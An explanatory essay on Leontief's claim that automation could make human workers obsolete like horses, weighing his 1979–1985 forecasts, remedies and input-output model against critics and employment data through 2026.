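Leontief saw no law that workers who lose their jobs in one industry must be able to find them in another, and he pointed out that horses had not. He acknowledged that people were moving into services, partly because richer households spend more of their income on them and partly because firms were buying services they had once provided for themselves. But this shift has to slow down as services come to make up nearly the whole economy, and computers were already replacing mental work in offices faster than in heavy industry. Employment figures show only the net effect of job losses to machines and the shift into services,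 so they can stay high until the shift ends.

He was also skeptical that investment would create enough new jobs. In 1979 he estimated that creating one job took $20,000 of investment, up from about $10,000 twenty years earlier. A member of his research team had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and employed fewer than fifty people per shift. These figures are weak evidence for his case, because investment per worker rises in any economy that is getting richer, and for most of modern history wages have risen along with it.

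Conversable Economist objects that the 1982 essay has very little about new industries and the goods they would offer. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) developed this objection into a model, which they presented as an answer to the horse comparison. They order tasks by complexity. Machines take over tasks from the bottom, while inventors add new, more complex tasks at the top, where people have the advantage. If both processes advance at the same speed, people keep the same number of tasks. The economy also tends to correct itself. When automation runs ahead, labor becomes cheaper, so inventors gain less from automating the next task and more from creating new work for people.

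Acemoglu and Restrepo use American job titles to show that new tasks have been a large source of work. About 60 percent of the roughly 50 million jobs that the United States added between 1980 and 2015 came from the faster growth of occupations with new titles. In 2000, about 70 percent of software developers had new job titles. But in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, if machines become cheap enough relative to wages, nobody has a reason to invent tasks for people, and production becomes completely automated. They call this outcome Leontief's "horse equilibrium." They also assume that people are better than machines at new and complex tasks, which Leontief doubted, so the model cannot settle the disagreement. He said in a 1983 newspaper interview, which they cite, that he did not think new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job.

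Acemoglu and Restrepo write that horses, unlike people, had no comparative advantage in new tasks, but the use of horses in English transport grew for decades after the railways arrived. Railways did destroy the long-distance coach trade. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But the railways needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million.

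Then the internal combustion engine arrived, and it could do nearly everything horses did. The change was slow at first, and even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1950 the country's horse population was 70 percent below its peak, and by 1960 it was 85 percent below, at about three million. Someone in 1900 could have cited decades of evidence that new technology always created new work for horses. The same kind of evidence about people is therefore less reassuring than it looks, though people can learn a far wider range of tasks than horses can.

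### People as owners and buyers

Unlike horses, people can also own the machines. In his 1982 essay, Leontief described a prosperous Iowa farm family that had once worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. Fifty years later, the family had far more machinery and worked much shorter hours. Its income from labor might even have fallen, but income from the machinery more than made up for that. The change was nearly painless because the same family received both kinds of income.

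The change was painless for the families who stayed in farming. Conversable Economist points out that agriculture's share of American workers fell from between 25 and 30 percent to 2 or 3 percent over those fifty years, so most of the family's neighbors had left farming. Ownership protects people who own enough, but it does not make their labor valuable. A worker with no savings is in the position Ricardo described in his letter about machines that do all the work.

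Another objection is that workers, unlike horses, are also customers. If they lost their wages, the argument goes, firms would have nobody to sell to and no reason to automate. But owners can spend too, and firms can sell them houses, travel or more machines. A sudden loss of wages could cause a slump, as the Triple Revolution committee feared, but firms wouldn't necessarily rehire people, since each firm would still choose the cheaper method for whatever it could sell.

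Leontief imagined an extreme case in which humanity was back in Paradise, with machines providing every good. Nobody would have a job or a wage, and without new ways to distribute income, he wrote, "everyone would starve in Paradise." He did not expect people to let that happen. In 1979 he had written that "human beings are not horses," because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote.

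## When it would happen: Leontief's forecasts, his remedies and the record since

Leontief did not say when labor would become obsolete, and his comments on when joblessness would rise varied. In 1979 he called involuntary technological unemployment an "incipient threat" to the United States. By December 1984 he and a colleague had modeled the whole American economy to the year 2000. In an interview that month, published as *Why Economics Needs Input-Output Analysis* (1985), he said he expected no "pronounced general technological unemployment" before 2000.

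### From leisure to joblessness

Leontief's 1979 warning is based on the number of hours worked. Suppose output per hour doubles over a generation while total output grows by half. The country then needs a quarter fewer hours of work. If workers choose to cut their week from 40 hours to 30, that is voluntary technological unemployment in Leontief's sense. If they keep the 40-hour week, one worker in four has no job, which is the involuntary kind. If total output also doubles, the country needs as many hours as before, and neither kind of unemployment occurs.

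Americans had taken the first route until the mid-1940s, by staying in school longer and working a shorter week. With the week no longer shrinking, Leontief expected unemployment to build slowly and persist when business recovered.

A workweek that has stopped getting shorter does not prove that joblessness is coming, because output may grow fast enough to use the extra hours. Leontief gave more direct evidence in his 1982 essay, writing that unemployment had been rising from one business cycle to the next. This was true at the time. Conversable Economist notes that the rate was above 10 percent from the month the essay appeared until June 1983.

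Leontief conceded that technology was never the only cause of technological unemployment, which would not occur if the population started to shrink or if workers accepted lower and lower wages. He expected people to blame whichever cause suited the policy they already favored. Those who wanted higher profits, for example, would blame high wages.

### Shorter hours and a second source of income

Leontief considered several remedies in 1979 and rejected most of them. He thought wage cuts would only delay the replacement of workers by machines, as smaller rations of oats would have delayed the replacement of horses. He called favoring labor-intensive methods "Luddite medicine" that would slow technical progress and do more damage than the unemployment. Investment would help, but he expected the cost of creating one job to reach $50,000 or more within twenty years. Faster investment would also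 speed up the introduction of labor-saving machines.

Leontief proposed resuming the reduction of working hours and making up the lost pay from outside the wage. For example, a worker who earns $20 an hour makes $800 in a 40-hour week but only $600 in a 30-hour week. The employer could restore the lost pay by raising the wage to $26.67, but labor would then cost a third more per hour, giving the employer more reason to buy machines instead. Leontief objected that raises large enough to bring back the voluntary decline in hours would take so much of the national income that investment and growth would suffer. He preferred to leave the hourly wage unchanged and have public programs supply the missing $200.

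He thought the United States already had the beginnings of such a system in its taxes, Social Security, medical insurance and unemployment benefits. He also pointed to European countries that paid supplementary benefits to people on short hours. The Triple Revolution committee had wanted to guarantee an income whether or not people worked, whereas Leontief wanted to share out the jobs as well as the income.

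A tax on profits to fund the transfers could reduce investment just as higher wages would. In the 1984 interview Leontief suggested replacing the income tax with a sales tax with much higher rates on luxuries, and leaving reinvested income untaxed. He did not connect this proposal to shorter hours, but it would fund transfers while taking less from investment.

The Iowa farm family was Leontief's model for the result, but a factory worker owns no machinery, so the government would have to arrange the second income. Timothy Taylor, who writes Conversable Economist, thought Leontief had overlooked the neighbors who left farming. Transfers alone would not have found them new work. Taylor also sees a conflict in Leontief's politics. Leontief wanted management and labor to work out these policies together, with government support, and he wanted nothing to obstruct new technology, even indirectly.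 But new technology most threatens the managers and workers of existing firms. Taylor would tax high incomes, subsidize low-wage work and spend more on schools and retraining.

Leontief relied on voters to prevent the outcome in which everyone starves in Paradise. If horses could vote, he joked in the interview, Congress would declare a reserve of 20 million of them essential to national defense. The defense secretary would ask for $50 billion to maintain it, and the Republicans might trim that to $35 billion. The joke depends on the economy being able to afford the horses easily, and he believed it could support people just as easily. He thought the country would soon produce enough for everyone on a thirty-hour week.

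### A model of automation to the year 2000

Leontief built his first input-output tables, for the American economy of 1919 and 1929, to study the effects of technological change. Half a century later he used the method to forecast those effects. He and Faye Duchin, a colleague at New York University, published the forecasts as a report, *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963–2000*, in 1984 and as a book, *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, in 1986.

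An input-output model starts from what final buyers want and works back to the workers needed to supply it. In its simplest form it consists of two equations:

x = Ax + y

jobs = Lx

Here y is the amount of each good that goes to final buyers, and x is the total amount each industry must produce. A gives the amount of each good an industry uses per unit of output, and L gives the number of workers it needs in each occupation per unit of output.

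An invented economy makes cars and steel. Each $1 million of cars uses $250,000 of steel, and a fifth of all steel goes back into making steel. To deliver $100 million of cars, the economy has to produce $31.25 million of steel. If carmakers employ two clerks per $1 million of output and steelmakers four, the cars require 200 clerks in carmaking and 125 in steelmaking. A forecaster who expects computers to halve the clerks needed per unit of output halves these numbers in L, and the total falls from 325 to about 163. The forecaster then adds computers to the goods the economy must make, which creates some jobs elsewhere.

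The method has the advantage of counting those other jobs, but the forecaster has to supply the changes in A and L. The real model covered 53 occupations and also calculated how much new equipment growing industries would need. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987), in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, point out that the latest of its three input-output tables dated from 1977, before most of the automation the model was meant to forecast.

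The assumptions about typing show how the forecast worked. Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor saved 80 percent of the labor of typing and that 70 percent of typists would have one by 1990. The same amount of work would therefore need 56 percent fewer typists. They also assumed that 24 percent of secretaries typed full time and the rest typed for a fifth of their day, so typing made up about 39 percent of secretarial work. Word processors would then save about 22 percent of secretaries' labor, before counting the savings from networks that linked office machines.

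They ran four scenarios. The first assumed no further automation after 1980, the second a moderate spread of computers and the third a rapid one. All three took their demand forecasts mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and required more workers than the country was likely to have. The fourth kept the technology of the third but scaled demand down until the available workers could meet it. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) reports the fourth scenario's results for 1982 to 1995, using data that Duchin supplied.

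| Occupation | 1982 (millions) | 1995 forecast (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 107.3 | 143.8 | +34% |
| Professionals | 16.3 | 25.9 | +59% |
| Managers | 11.2 | 12.5 | +11% |
| Farmers and farm workers | 3.3 | 4.8 | +46% |
| All clerical workers | 18.0 | 17.8 | −1% |
| Secretaries | 5.0 | 4.6 | −7% |
| Office machine operators | 0.8 | 0.2 | −72% |
| Cashiers | 1.6 | 2.2 | +39% |

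The fourth scenario cannot predict mass unemployment, because it assumes full employment. In the more informative third scenario, the economy ran short of workers even with rapid automation. According to the publisher's description, Leontief and Duchin's *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986) therefore concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the transition went smoothly.

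In the interview Leontief gave two further reasons for calm. The first was that economies change slowly. If someone erased the industries' names from the current American input-output table and from one forty years older, he said, a reader could still tell which industry was which. The second was that fewer young people would be looking for their first job. He predicted that the president in 2000 would take credit for low unemployment that was due to birth control. He repeated the horse comparison in the same interview, so he still held his long-run claim but expected the change to take longer.

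### What the model left out

Hunt and Hunt's first criticism was of the forecast growth in farm jobs, which no one expected to happen. The model allowed no gains in productivity except from computers. Since computers did little farm work, the only way to grow more food in the model was to hire more people. The same assumption inflated the forecasts for many other occupations that computers hardly affected.

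Hunt and Hunt's second criticism was that the study combined a conventional forecast of demand with a revolution in how offices worked. If computers made office work so much cheaper, they argued, prices would fall, people would buy more of the services that depend on it, and firms would invent new ones. The model therefore understated the need for labor by holding demand fixed, but it also overstated that need by leaving out other kinds of progress. The shortage of workers it projected is weak evidence because nobody knows which error was larger.

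The telephone industry shows how much demand can matter. In his example of the disappearing operators, Leontief assumed a constant number of calls. Denny and Fuss studied four occupations at Bell Canada between 1952 and 1972, when customers were learning to dial long-distance calls themselves. According to the National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987), automation reduced the labor needed per unit of output, most of all in the least skilled work, but employment in these occupations grew because output rose more than enough to offset this. But the same review also cites Paul Osterman's finding that industries installing computers in the 1970s first cut clerks and managers, then rehired within a few years, but generally not enough to make up for the losses.

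Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would increase demand for typing only temporarily. Hunt and Hunt expected a lasting increase, because people produce more drafts and form letters when changes are easy to make. Leontief himself said in the interview that anyone who put word processors in an office knew that demand for typists was rising, though he expected the labor-saving effect to catch up soon.

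When computers first entered offices, many people predicted that millions of clerical jobs would disappear. Instead, the number rose from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980, and from 15 to 19 percent of all employment (Riche 1982). With this history in mind, Hunt and Hunt found no persuasive evidence that clerical employment would decline significantly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected it to grow by 26.5 percent between 1982 and 1995.

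The outcome fell between the two forecasts. The Bureau's household survey counted about 16.4 million administrative support workers, including clerical workers, in 1983 and 18.4 million in 1995, a rise of 12 percent. This category leaves out cashiers, so it is smaller than the one in the table. Total employment grew by about a quarter, so clerical work shrank as a share of all jobs, as Leontief and Duchin had expected, but more slowly than they had forecast. Their forecast for managers was much less accurate, as the number of managers grew by about 60 percent over the same years instead of the 11 percent they had predicted.

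Congress's Office of Technology Assessment predicted in *Automation of America's Offices* (1985) that office jobs would most likely peak in the 1990s and then fall. By 2013 the United States had lost almost two million clerical jobs in six years while gaining 387,000 managers, according to The Globe and Mail's *Clerks and Cashiers* (2013). The deep recession that began at the end of 2007 accounts for some of the loss, but would not alone explain why managers gained jobs while clerks lost them. Leontief and Duchin correctly identified which office workers were most exposed, but the absolute decline in clerical jobs came a decade or more later than they forecast.

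### Unemployment since the warning

Leontief's claim that each business cycle left unemployment higher is easy to check. The fairest comparison is between good years, just before a recession.

| Year | Average US unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 3.5% |
| 1973 | 4.9% |
| 1979 | 5.8% |
| 1989 | 5.3% |
| 2000 | 4.0% |
| 2007 | 4.6% |
| 2019 | 3.7% |

Unemployment did rise, as Leontief observed, but the rise ended almost as soon as he described it. The 4.0 percent unemployment rate in 2000 contradicts his 1979 warning but fits his 1984 interview. His reasoning about birth control was also partly right, since the labor force grew less than half as fast in the 1990s as in the 1970s. But slower labor force growth cannot explain why employers also found work for tens of millions more people.

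Unemployment was again 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, as HRD America (December 2026) reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. This is strong evidence that automation had not yet produced mass joblessness. It is a poor guide to the coming years, because the number of horses was also still growing in 1900, before machines replaced them.

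The unemployment rate also excludes people who have stopped looking for work. Among men aged 25 to 54, the share working or looking for work fell from about 94 percent in 1979 to about 89 percent in the mid-2020s. Some of these men may be technologically unemployed in Leontief's sense, though illness, disability benefits and prison records also keep men out of work. Over the same period, women taking jobs raised the share of all people aged 25 to 54 with work from about 75 to about 80 percent, whereas a general surplus of labor should have lowered it.

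Counts of layoffs measure displacement more directly. Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers ordinarily lay off each month. The count can be too high if companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It can also be far too low, because it leaves out people whom firms never hired, the hidden effect that Michael described in 1962. It also doesn't show whether the people laid off found other work, which is what Leontief doubted.

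### Hours and labor's share

Leontief was right that the decline in hours had stopped. The manufacturing week was about 40 hours in 1979 by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, and is about 40 hours now. But he expected joblessness to follow if hours stayed the same, and it did not, because output grew enough for a much larger workforce to be employed at nearly the same hours.

His explanation for the stall, that real wages had risen too slowly, fits the later evidence less well. Between 1995 and 2024 the real hourly pay of production and nonsupervisory workers in private industry rose by about a quarter, yet their average week shortened by only about half an hour. Slow wage growth may have mattered in the 1970s and 1980s, but people also seem to have preferred more goods and services to more free time.

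Leontief had asked in 1966 how technology would divide income between workers and owners. Labor's share of the output of nonfarm businesses was a little over 60 percent in 1979 and about the same in 2000. By the third quarter of 2025 it had fallen to about 54 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. He had predicted a decline, but it began two decades after his warning. Besides technology, economists blame foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms.

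Autor and Salomons (2018) tried to isolate technology's effect, using four decades of data on industries in many countries. They measured automation by the productivity gains that the same industry made across countries. When an industry automated, it lost jobs and paid a smaller share of its income to labor. Other industries made up for the lost jobs, partly because they could buy its products more cheaply and partly because total demand grew, but they did not offset the fall in labor's share. The measure is broad, since an industry can become more productive for reasons other than automation. Even so, Leontief tended to expect job losses and a falling labor share together, and the study found only the falling share across the economy as a whole.

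Pay can rise even when labor's share of income falls. If output per hour doubles while labor's share falls from 62 to 54 percent, average pay per hour still rises by 74 percent, measured in what the economy produces. American workers have been in roughly this position since 1979, gaining more slowly than owners. For labor to become obsolete in Leontief's sense, its share would have to fall so much faster than output per hour rose that a week's pay no longer covered the cost of living.
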